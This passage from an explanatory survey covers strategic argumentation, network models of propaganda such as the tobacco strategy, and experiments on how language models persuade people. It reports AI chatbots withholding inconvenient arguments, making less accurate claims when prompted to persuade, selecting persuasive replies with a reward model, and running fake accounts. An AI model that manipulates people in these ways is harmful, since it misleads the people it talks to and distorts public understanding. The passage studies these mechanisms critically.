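These conditions concern what each participant knows, so a council can't satisfy them by changing how it counts arguments. But it can change what participants know by publishing the report. The resident will then state *d* herself, since *d* defends her objection, and the chatbot will gain nothing by staying silent. Conversely, *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes debates in which players take turns and know only the public arguments and their own, so they gain an advantage by keeping their arguments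 private. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, examines strategy-proofness under a bolder rule of Dung's, which accepts a largest possible set of arguments that defends itself.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses an approach that needs no diagram of attacks. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 cases, 32 favour one economist's view and 8 favour the other's, but the politician doesn't know which view has the 32 and has time to check only four examples from each economist. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which view has more support.

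The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as one for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more cases to choose from is more likely to satisfy it. In one version, the politician ranks all possible groups of four cases at random and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked group. The better-supported economist has 35,960 groups to choose from and the other has 70, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% if each submitted a single case.

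This rule makes selection work against the side with less evidence, but it counts cases without assessing their quality. It also needs two informed opponents and a judge who can check whatever they submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete, so it is probably impractical for large debates in general. A resident who talks to the council's chatbot alone gets none of this protection, because there is no informed opponent to challenge it.

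### Turning conversations into diagrams

To use any of these methods, a person or program must convert ordinary language into arguments and attacks, and small errors in the conversion can change the verdict. If a program reads the whole Mill Street discussion, including *d*, but doesn't record that *d* attacks *c*, it will accept *a*, just as it would if someone had withheld the report.

People don't agree on the links either. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, give the example of two passengers whose travel app says their train will be on time. One trusts the app and takes this as support for arriving on time, while the other has found the app unreliable and thinks it has no bearing. Most everyday arguments leave a premise or conclusion unstated, and listeners fill the gap differently. *Empirical Evaluation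 of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) compared the intended diagrams of two dialogues with the ones participants produced, and argued for including support and degrees of belief.

Even an agreed diagram of the arguments may not predict what people accept. Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment in which a dispute about a weather forecast and one about a used car had the same formal structure, but participants judged them differently. People may also have reasons they never mention. In another of their examples, a chatbot trying to help a smoker quit recommends yoga. The chatbot has no record of any argument attacking this suggestion, but the smoker ends the conversation because she uses a wheelchair and the classes don't suit her.

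Hunter and colleagues' own framework deals with some of this by letting degrees of belief, and the rules for how one argument affects another, vary from person to person. That makes the model more realistic but requires far more information about each person.

A language model's beliefs are even harder to establish. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out that such models contain no explicit record of beliefs, intentions or commitments to inspect. They propose checking the model's statements instead. A separate program would question the model or observe its conversations, translate its assertions into logical rules, and test whether these contradict a specification of acceptable behaviour. If the chatbot asserted that closures raise footfall and that higher footfall raises takings, and the specification forbade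 inferring higher takings from a closure, the program would report a contradiction. They acknowledge that the fault might lie in the specification.

They also say that reliably translating conversation into formal states is an open problem, and they call for empirical studies. Evidence that the approach works on real conversations is scarce. Brännström and colleagues demonstrated their framework on a few lines of one conversation and supplied the participants' beliefs themselves, and Arisaka and colleagues left their experiments to a later paper.

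For now, the most practical use of these theories may be to check conversations for important omissions, which doesn't require modelling anyone's beliefs. A tester who has the council's report could list the arguments in it that the chatbot never mentioned, add each one to the diagram of the conversation, and recalculate the verdict. If adding an argument reverses the verdict, as adding *d* does, the omission deserves a closer look, whether or not it was deliberate.

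## What do models predict when a few arguers mislead a whole community?

Most people learn about subjects like trade or medicine from many sources, which also learn from one another. A diagram of one discussion can show that a withheld report changed the verdict, but it doesn't show this wider exchange. Network epistemology models the exchange with simulated agents that gather evidence, share it with their contacts and update their beliefs. Researchers can then add a persuader to a community that would otherwise find the truth and see what changes.

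### The tobacco strategy

In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of six large American tobacco companies agreed to counter this research with scientific research of their own. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the industry's method the tobacco strategy.

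Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled two ways an industry can mislead a community. In selective sharing, the industry promotes independent research that suits it. In biased production, it runs its own studies and publishes only those with favourable results.

Their model adapts one that Bala and Goyal published in 1998. Scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, with a new one that succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε. They don't know whether the new treatment is better by ε or worse by ε, and each starts with a random credence that it is better. Policy makers run no tests and start out sceptical, with credences between 0 and 0.5. Each round has four steps:

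1. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment on n patients. The others use the old one and learn nothing about the new one from doing so.
2. Each scientist applies Bayes' rule to their own results and those of their contacts.
3. Each policy maker does the same with the results of the k scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist looks through all the results, picks out the studies in which the new treatment failed more often than it succeeded, and sends them to every policy maker, who updates on them too.

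A run ends when every scientist is at least 99% sure that the new treatment is better, or when they have all given up on it. Weatherall and colleagues excluded the runs in which every scientist gave up, which made up at most a tenth of the data.

In many settings of this model, the policy makers become nearly certain that the old treatment is better while the scientists become nearly certain of the truth, even though nobody falsifies a study or keeps one from being published. Without the propagandist, policy makers lag only slightly behind the scientists.

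### Who wins the tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. On average,

credence next round = Y_P × Y_S × credence this round

where the scientists' effect, Y_S, is always above 1 and the propagandist's, Y_P, is always below 1. It is easier to see who wins by using odds. As with the company's twenty trials, only the difference between successes and failures matters, and each surplus success multiplies a policy maker's odds by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε).

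Suppose twenty scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients per round, and it succeeds 55% of the time. The average study then has one more success than failures, but about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, with an average surplus of three. The propagandist finds about five such studies per round, with a total of about 16 surplus failures. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists gets ten surplus successes from them and 16 surplus failures from the propagandist, which multiplies her odds by about 0.3. A starting credence of 0.25 falls to about 0.001 after five average rounds.

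To move towards the truth, she would have to listen to at least 16 of the twenty scientists. That number depends heavily on how hard the question is and how large the studies are:

| Success rate of the new treatment | Patients per study | Scientists she must listen to, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 2 |

In the simulations, too, policy makers do better when they consult more scientists, when the treatments differ more and when studies are larger. Adding scientists doesn't generally help if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, because the new scientists also produce misleading results for the propagandist to share.

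Part of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because a policy maker may receive the same study from both its author and the propagandist and count it twice. If she recognised the repeats, she would need to listen to only nine scientists in the table's first case. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting. The propagandist was weaker, but the results were qualitatively similar.

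A propagandist also has more time to mislead the public when scientists share results with fewer colleagues. If the twenty scientists all share results with one another, a scientist who starts at 0.5 will typically pass 0.99 within two rounds. If they form a ring and each shares only with two neighbours, this takes about eight rounds, and the propagandist can send misleading studies throughout. Kevin Zollman had earlier found that sparse networks can help scientists by making them less likely to settle too early on a wrong answer. Weatherall and colleagues found that the delay can harm the public when the propagandist is winning.

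The best network may also depend on whether the agents in it are biased. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* reports a later model in which a highly connected scientific network makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory when agents are unbiased. When agents are biased, a moderately connected network works best.

### Paid research and "fair" reporting

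In biased production, the propagandist runs studies with the same honest methods as everyone else but publishes only the unfavourable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. Suppose the propagandist has 1,000 patients and the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of favouring the old treatment. If the propagandist instead ran a hundred studies of ten patients, the published ones would contain about 79 more failures than successes. With a thousand studies of one patient, they would contain about 450 more.

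According to Weatherall and colleagues, selective sharing is often a better strategy for a propagandist than running its own studies, especially when the scientific community is large and the question is hard. In the example, the propagandist gets 16 surplus failures for free by sharing selectively. To match that with its own ten-patient studies, it would need to run as many as all twenty scientists combined. Single-patient studies would be far cheaper, but real readers would probably ignore them. Paid research can also lose credibility once people know who funded it.

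Companies can also fund scientists whose existing methods tend to give favourable results, a practice that Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection. In one case, companies funded trials that tested whether heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which they did. Later trials that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die.

People who don't intend to mislead can have a milder version of the propagandist's effect. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues modelled balanced reporting with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source and reports one study for each side every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist reported two studies chosen at random, and often much more slowly.

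The example with twenty scientists shows why. On average, a study that favours the new treatment has about 3.6 more successes than failures, and one that favours the old treatment has about 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair, with one study of each kind, therefore adds a surplus of only about 0.5 successes, compared with 2 for a random pair and 20 for all the studies together.

### Should policy makers discount the propagandist?

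The main objection to this model is that its policy makers carelessly treat the propagandist's studies like any others. The patient who knew that the company's chatbot left out failures could allow for the omissions. A policy maker could also allow for missing studies if she knew that twenty scientists were testing the new treatment and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable study. She would expect about five such studies per round if the treatment were better and ten if it were worse, so receiving five would be evidence that it was better.

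That correction requires knowing who the propagandist is and how many studies exist. Weatherall and colleagues note that propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists, and some really are. They suggest that policy makers could adjust how they revise their beliefs when evidence may be filtered, or look for sources whose results differ statistically from everyone else's. They leave open how well either approach would work.

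Cruder forms of discounting can do harm. O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) changed the basic model so that agents treat one another's evidence as uncertain, and found that communities could split into lasting camps. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents always reached a consensus when they treated all evidence alike, but discounting could polarise them on several topics at once. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus.

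Suspicion doesn't always protect agents from propaganda. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), agents that tried to detect lies resisted one speaker's self-promotion much better than uncritical agents. Two agents that doubted the speaker from the start grew more sceptical at first, but their opinion of the speaker began to rise after five rounds of propaganda.

A persuader can also mislead people with facts they have no reason to discount. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) studied companies that draw attention to real causes of a harm other than their own products. Coca-Cola, for example, funded and publicised research on how exercise affects weight. The tobacco industry promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer.

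Suppose the Mill Street resident thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the neighbouring closure was bad for trade and, independently, a 0.5 probability that heavy roadworks took place there. She thinks takings would fall with probability 0.1 if neither was true, 0.8 if one was and 0.9 if both were. When she learns that takings fell, the probability she gives to the closure being bad for trade rises to 0.65. If the chatbot then tells her, truthfully, that there were heavy roadworks, it drops to 0.53. O'Connor and Freeborn use the same reasoning for colds and pollen as causes of sneezing.

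She has reasoned correctly, and distrusting the chatbot would not help much because she can check the roadworks herself. But if the closure did hurt trade, she is now further from the truth. Technology companies can use the same tactic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites industry research that partly attributes social media's harms to users' negative attitudes towards it.

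### Exchanging different kinds of evidence

Evidence in Weatherall and colleagues' model is always another batch of successes and failures. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, introduced NormAN, a framework in which agents exchange different facts about the same question. It has three parts:

- *A world*: a causal network in which each fact has a probability that depends on its causes. One example links lung cancer to smoking, breathlessness and X-ray results.
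- *Agents*: simulated reasoners who look for facts, share them and update by Bayes' rule. In the basic version, they know the causal network but not which facts are true.
- *A social network*: the links along which agents can share facts.

To set up a run, the program first sets the claim, such as "the patient has lung cancer," to true or false. It then draws the other facts at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the claim is true. If 20% of people with lung cancer had bronchitis, a simulated patient with lung cancer would have a 20% chance of having it. Some facts will therefore support the wrong conclusion by chance.

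*Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) used NormAN to study a community of 30 agents with nine possible pieces of evidence. Each agent had two contacts on average and could share one piece of evidence per step. In some runs, industry interests influenced a quarter of the agents in one of two ways, though these agents never reported anything false. "Obfuscating" agents looked first for the evidence they expected to be least informative. "Misleading" agents had immediate access to any evidence that happened to point to the wrong conclusion, and shared only that.

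Schöppl measured error as the typical distance between agents' beliefs and the belief that all nine pieces of evidence would justify, and polarisation as the typical distance between agents' beliefs and the community's average. The results are averages over 100 runs of each version.

Without industry influence, error started at about a third and fell quickly, and most communities settled on the best-supported belief after 60 to 70 steps. Obfuscating agents increased error and polarisation from about step 10, and both were still elevated at step 100. The agents filled the limited channels with uninformative evidence and did not pass on better evidence they received.

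Misleading agents had a stronger effect. They roughly doubled the error between steps 10 and 50, and the relative gap then grew as the uninfluenced communities approached the best-supported belief. Polarisation started at more than twice its usual level and stayed higher throughout. These averages include the 20% of runs in which the misleading agents had nothing to share because no evidence pointed the wrong way. But the averages also include the industry agents' own beliefs, which probably account for some of the difference.

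In one run, two of the nine pieces of evidence pointed the wrong way. These two spread so quickly that nearly all the scientists came to believe the wrong answer, so error was high and polarisation was low. A policy maker who surveyed the scientists at that point would have found a broad but mistaken consensus.

Schöppl describes the model as a best case. The agents reason perfectly from what they hear, hearing the same fact again adds nothing, and industry can't create new misleading evidence because the stock of facts is fixed. The community therefore eventually finds all the evidence, and even the misleading agents help by revealing part of it. But the agents don't ask why a colleague chose to share a particular fact, so the objection about discounting applies here too.

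### Polarisation without a propagandist

Facts in NormAN work as reasons for or against a claim. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such reasons from arguments that link premises to a conclusion. Gregor Betz's theory of dialectical structures represents the latter. In his theory, an agent can accept or reject any statement, but an agent who accepts all the premises of a valid argument must also accept its conclusion.

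Suppose two residents believe that most shoppers drive and that drivers will not come without parking, but deny that the closure will hurt trade. A neighbour points out that the first two beliefs together imply the closure will hurt trade. One resident accepts this conclusion, while the other decides that fewer shoppers drive than he thought. Each resident's beliefs are consistent again, but the two now disagree.

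Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, simulated debates among 50 agents about 20 statements. Agents whose views became inconsistent moved to the nearest consistent set of views, choosing at random between equally near ones. They paid no attention to what anyone else believed. In each debate, all the agents used one strategy for making arguments:

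- *Fortify*: argue from one's own beliefs to another of one's own beliefs.
- *Attack*: argue from one's own beliefs to something the other agent rejects.
- *Convert*: argue from the other agent's beliefs to one of one's own.
- *Undercut*: argue from the other agent's beliefs to something that agent rejects.

Kopecky measured polarisation by how much more agents agreed with members of their own cluster than with outsiders, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the end of a typical debate, about 16 of more than a million sets of views remained consistent with the arguments. Average polarisation was then 0.41 with attack, 0.39 with fortify, 0.31 with undercut and 0.29 with convert. When debates started with two completely opposed camps, convert and undercut brought the camps closer together, while attack and fortify left them just as far apart.

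In an earlier model, Singer and colleagues also found polarisation among agents they treated as rational, but those agents could remember only a few reasons, and the polarisation disappeared when they had perfect memory. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, found polarisation among twelve agents who forgot nothing and could suspend judgement. Fortify could even divide agents who began by agreeing on 80% of the statements. If a debate continues until only one consistent set of views remains, everyone has to agree, but real debates may never get that far.

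None of these agents is trying to mislead anyone, so polarisation alone is not evidence that someone has manipulated a community. The model also doesn't specify which statements are true, so it can't show whether polarised agents are less accurate.

*Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (Betz, 2021) replaced formal arguments with English text. Twenty agents built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, discussed whether drugs should be legal. Each agent held up to eight short posts in memory, and Betz measured its opinion by how likely GPT-2 was to continue those posts with a claim for legalisation rather than one against.

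As in the formal models, agents that only passed on existing posts polarised if they preferred posts that confirmed their opinions or came from like-minded agents. When agents wrote new posts, their writing style mattered more than how they chose what to read. More than 70% of debates ended in full consensus when the settings favoured predictable text, compared with fewer than 2% when they favoured surprising text. The prompt for new posts said that the agent more or less agreed with its peers, which may have encouraged consensus. The posts were also written by GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would behave. The experiment is still useful because it shows an effect that formal models leave out when their agents can't invent new arguments.

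### Applying the models to AI persuaders

These simulations show that certain mechanisms are enough to mislead or divide a community without lies or faulty logic, but not how large the effects are in the real world. In the example with twenty scientists, the number a policy maker must consult falls from 16 to 2 when studies grow from ten patients to a hundred, and real debates have no agreed values for such quantities. Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record as well as their model when they argue that the tobacco strategy helped delay regulation.

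AI would change the cost of persuasion, although selective sharing is already free in the model. The propagandist reads every study and reaches every policy maker at no expense, an assumption that fits a language model better than an industry that had to print pamphlets. Cost does limit biased production. A language model can't supply patients for a trial, but it can run many small analyses of existing data. Its operator can then publish only the favorable ones.

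The effect of sending more messages depends on whether people recognise repetition. In Weatherall and colleagues' main model, agents update their beliefs each time they receive a study, even if they have seen it before. In Schöppl's model, a repeated fact doesn't change beliefs, but it takes up an agent's one message per step. An AI persuader could describe the same study in many different ways, so that readers mistake the repeats for new evidence.

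The number of speakers may matter most, because the main defence in these models is to consult many independent sources. Suppose a policy maker follows 16 apparent scientists, which would be just enough to reach the truth in the first case in the table if all were real, but four are accounts that the propagandist runs with a language model. She gets only 12 surplus successes per round from the real scientists and at least 16 surplus failures from the propagandist, so she moves towards the wrong answer.

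## How far do conversations with AI move opinions, and what drives the effect?

Simulations can show that a persuader would pull a community off course, but not how far one conversation moves one person. The largest experiments on that question are by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three online studies between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The issue came from a politically balanced set of 707, and the model was told to persuade the participant of one side. Participants gave the usual ratings before and after, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

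Accounts of this work give the number of participants as either 76,977 or about 42,000, and both are right. The three studies had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, which adds up to 76,977. But many people took part in more than one study, so the total includes only 42,357 different people.

On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The smallest model moved opinion by about 1 point, which could have been chance, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by almost 12.

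A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking to one, and their supplementary tables show that the effects of the two formats faded at different rates. In the first study, conversation had an initial effect of 8.8 points and the message 6.1, but a month later the effects were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points.

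### What made the effect larger

The three studies varied many factors at once, so the factors can be compared on one scale. The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers, because a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment when participants were assigned to treatments at random. Without random assignment, something else might explain the difference.

| What changed | Added shift (pp) | Assigned at random? |
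|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 | Yes |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 | Yes |
| A second model choosing the replies (open models) | 2.3 | Yes |
| A second model choosing the replies (companies' own models) | 0.6 | Yes |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.3, not significant | Yes |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 | Yes |
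| Information about the participant | 0.4 | Yes |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | The model, but not its size |
| One more factual claim | 0.3 | No |

The effect of model size is hard to isolate because, although participants got their model at random, models of different sizes also differ in other ways. To limit this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same basic training for conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.8 points. They found no reliable link with size among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods. GPT-4o from March 2025 was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

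The two versions of GPT-4o are the most informative comparison, since they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The gap between them is larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. This shows that ordinary post-training can matter this much, but OpenAI has not published what it changed, so it is unclear which part made the difference.

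Personalisation had a smaller effect than many people had feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to sway voters with messages fitted to their personal data. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. In others, the training or the choice of replies also drew on details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on top of 8.5, and no method added a full point. These figures measure the effect of giving the model information about the participant in advance, not the effect of adapting to them during the conversation, since a model without that information can still respond to whatever the participant tells it.

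### How the persuasion-trained models worked

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This had no significant effect on persuasion.

The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. This one was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This procedure leaves the persuader unchanged, so a campaign could add it to any model that can write several drafts.

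Using a reward model to choose among drafts helped weak persuaders most. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51% increase reported in the paper's summary. It became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The companies' own models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

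The Llama result suggests that controlling the largest models would not be enough to control AI persuasion. A group with a modest budget could build a similar system, and none of the safeguards on commercial chatbots would apply to it.

### Do facts do the persuading?

Each model also received one of eight prompts at random. One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each of the others described a strategy from research on political persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to what other people think (norms), fitting the argument to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Across all the studies, the prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3.

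The researchers then used GPT-4o to measure claim density, the number of checkable claims in each conversation, which they call "information density". These are the results for the third study:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Shift compared with basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Techniques from parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
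| Basic | 4.3 | – |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Prompts that produced more claims were mostly more persuasive. The correlation across the studies was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect. Among the companies' models, it accounted for 75%.

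Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that packing a conversation with information is a key mechanism of AI persuasion. They may well be right, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the prompt works. They randomized which prompt a model received but not how many claims it then made, and a prompt changes other things too. A model told to draw out the participant's views first has fewer turns left for arguing, which could explain both deep canvassing's poor result and its low claim count.

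More claims did not always mean more persuasion. The norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic one but was slightly less persuasive. The gain per claim also varied. In the third study, the facts prompt added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. In the second set of conversations in the first study, it added 6.4 claims and 2.7 points, or 0.41 per claim. Perhaps extra claims matter less when there are already many, or perhaps a claim's effect depends on whether it addresses the participant's doubts. To isolate the effect of claims, an experiment would have to vary their number while keeping the strategy the same.

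Participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated even more strongly with persuasion across prompts, at 0.90. This supports the idea that people respond to information. But people may also be more likely to call a conversation informative after it has changed their opinion.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The facts prompt called for high-quality evidence, but the models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Overall, 81% scored above 50, which counted as accurate. The next table compares the facts prompt with the average of the other seven prompts in the third study, treating people who dropped out as if their opinions had not changed.

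| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 11.5 → 14.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 10.1 → 14.9 |
| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 8.6 → 11.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 8.3 → 10.2 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and contained 28 claims, or about one every twenty seconds, which left participants no real chance to check them. Grok-3 made the most claims and its claims were the least accurate, but GPT-4.5 was more persuasive with far fewer.

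Other changes followed the same pattern. The reward model made the open models more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive predicted combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. They averaged 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

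Even so, a model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among the open models with the same basic training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the third study, the reward model made the companies' models slightly more persuasive without measurably reducing their accuracy. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and did not change persuasiveness. The trade-off appeared mainly when something pushed a model to make many more claims, possibly because it ran out of facts it could state reliably.

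The false claims may also have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it persuaded no better than it did with the ordinary facts prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Experiments in which models argue for conspiracy theories test the effect of falsehood more directly.

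The accuracy figures are limited in two ways. Professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to validate the automatic scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (correlation 0.84), but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models in the table. Rating each claim individually also cannot detect selective use of evidence.

### Voters in three elections

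Opinions on an issue such as a tax or a rail fare may be fairly easy to change, since many people have barely thought about it. A choice between presidential candidates should be harder to change. PsyPost, a psychology news site, notes that earlier research on political advertising often found little change in voters' preferences in major campaigns.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, a team led by Hause Lin tested this by having voters talk with AI before the 2024 and 2025 national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed voters' preferences. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Lin also co-authored the *Science* paper, so the two studies are not wholly independent, but their results agree across four countries.

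The comparison with advertisements measures the effect per person, which favors conversation because it ignores how many people each method reaches. An advertisement takes half a minute, and people don't have to choose to see it. Suppose that it moves each viewer by half a point and a conversation moves each participant by 2 points. The advertisement still has the larger total effect if it reaches five people for every one who talks to the chatbot. An experiment with recruited participants can't show how many voters would choose to have such a conversation.

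### Why another study found no advantage for conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to test two older ideas. One is that a message works better when it fits the listener's traits and beliefs. The other, from the elaboration likelihood model, is that people change their minds more when they think hard about an argument, as they might when they have to answer it.

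In May 2024 they ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. Participants in the treatment groups met one of four persuaders:

- a single general message
- a single message fitted to the participant
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change

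Argyle and colleagues expected the four approaches to work in that order, from weakest to strongest. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points and also raised support for candidates who shared the model's position. But neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation was clearly more effective than the general message.

This seems to contradict the *Science* paper, where conversation increased a message's effect by about half. Sample size can explain part of the difference. For a 3-point effect, that increase would be 1.5 points, but Argyle and colleagues' experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. A 0.4-point gain from personalisation was far too small for them to detect.

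Their design suggests another reason. They tried to keep the arguments similar in content and quality across the four treatments, so that only the format would differ. If conversation persuades mainly because it gives a model room for more facts, holding the content steady would remove most of conversation's advantage, and the two results would support each other.

People who moved towards their opponents' position also did not consistently become more willing to see those opponents as reasonable, so a chatbot that shifts views on policy won't necessarily make politics less hostile.

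### Persuasion by telephone

Most of these experiments used text. *The sound of persuasion*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, had AI callers speak by phone with about 4,300 Americans. It examined the finding that men often persuade better than women in politics. The cause is hard to isolate with human speakers, because men and women differ in voice and also tend to argue differently. An AI caller can follow the same instructions with a male or a female voice.

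The calls lasted two to three minutes and were about either defence spending or aid to the poor. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век, software turned the participant's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The caller asked for the participant's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not announce it.

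On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's side. The AI's voice was randomly assigned to sound male or female, and this made no meaningful difference. That suggests the gap between male and female human speakers comes from something other than the sound of their voices. Women changed their minds more than men, but other differences between the men and women in the sample might explain that result, since sex can't be randomly assigned. Opinions moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

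A short call in an artificial voice can therefore persuade people, at least when they have agreed to take it. The *Science* study used a 2024 version of GPT-4o that was no longer new at the time, and current systems are far more capable.

### Measuring belief after every message

An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that most people didn't move and a few moved a lot. Before-and-after ratings also don't show when in the conversation people moved. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their belief again after each message from the persuader, GPT-5. The model always argued against the participant's initial leaning, on propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid".

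In a study of 84 participants, 44 hardly changed their beliefs. The other 40 shifted a good deal early on, then drifted partly back and settled. The final change on the study's measure averaged 0.04 in the first group and 0.44 in the second, so the overall average of about 0.23 would describe neither group well.

If the first messages cause most of the change in belief, persuading someone may not take a long conversation, and a study that measured belief only halfway through would overstate the final effect. A safeguard that steps in after several turns might also come too late.

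These findings are provisional. The method for sorting participants into groups always produces as many groups as the researchers request, even if people vary smoothly from unmoved to very moved. Moore and colleagues say that their groups mostly reflect how much participants' opinions moved in total. Asking participants for a number after every message may also change their answers, for instance by making them want to look consistent.

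Participants changed their opinions less when GPT-5 relied more on authority, such as by citing what a doctor had said, and the same was true in 750 debates from an earlier study. The styles were not assigned at random, so GPT-5 may have turned to authority because participants were already resisting.

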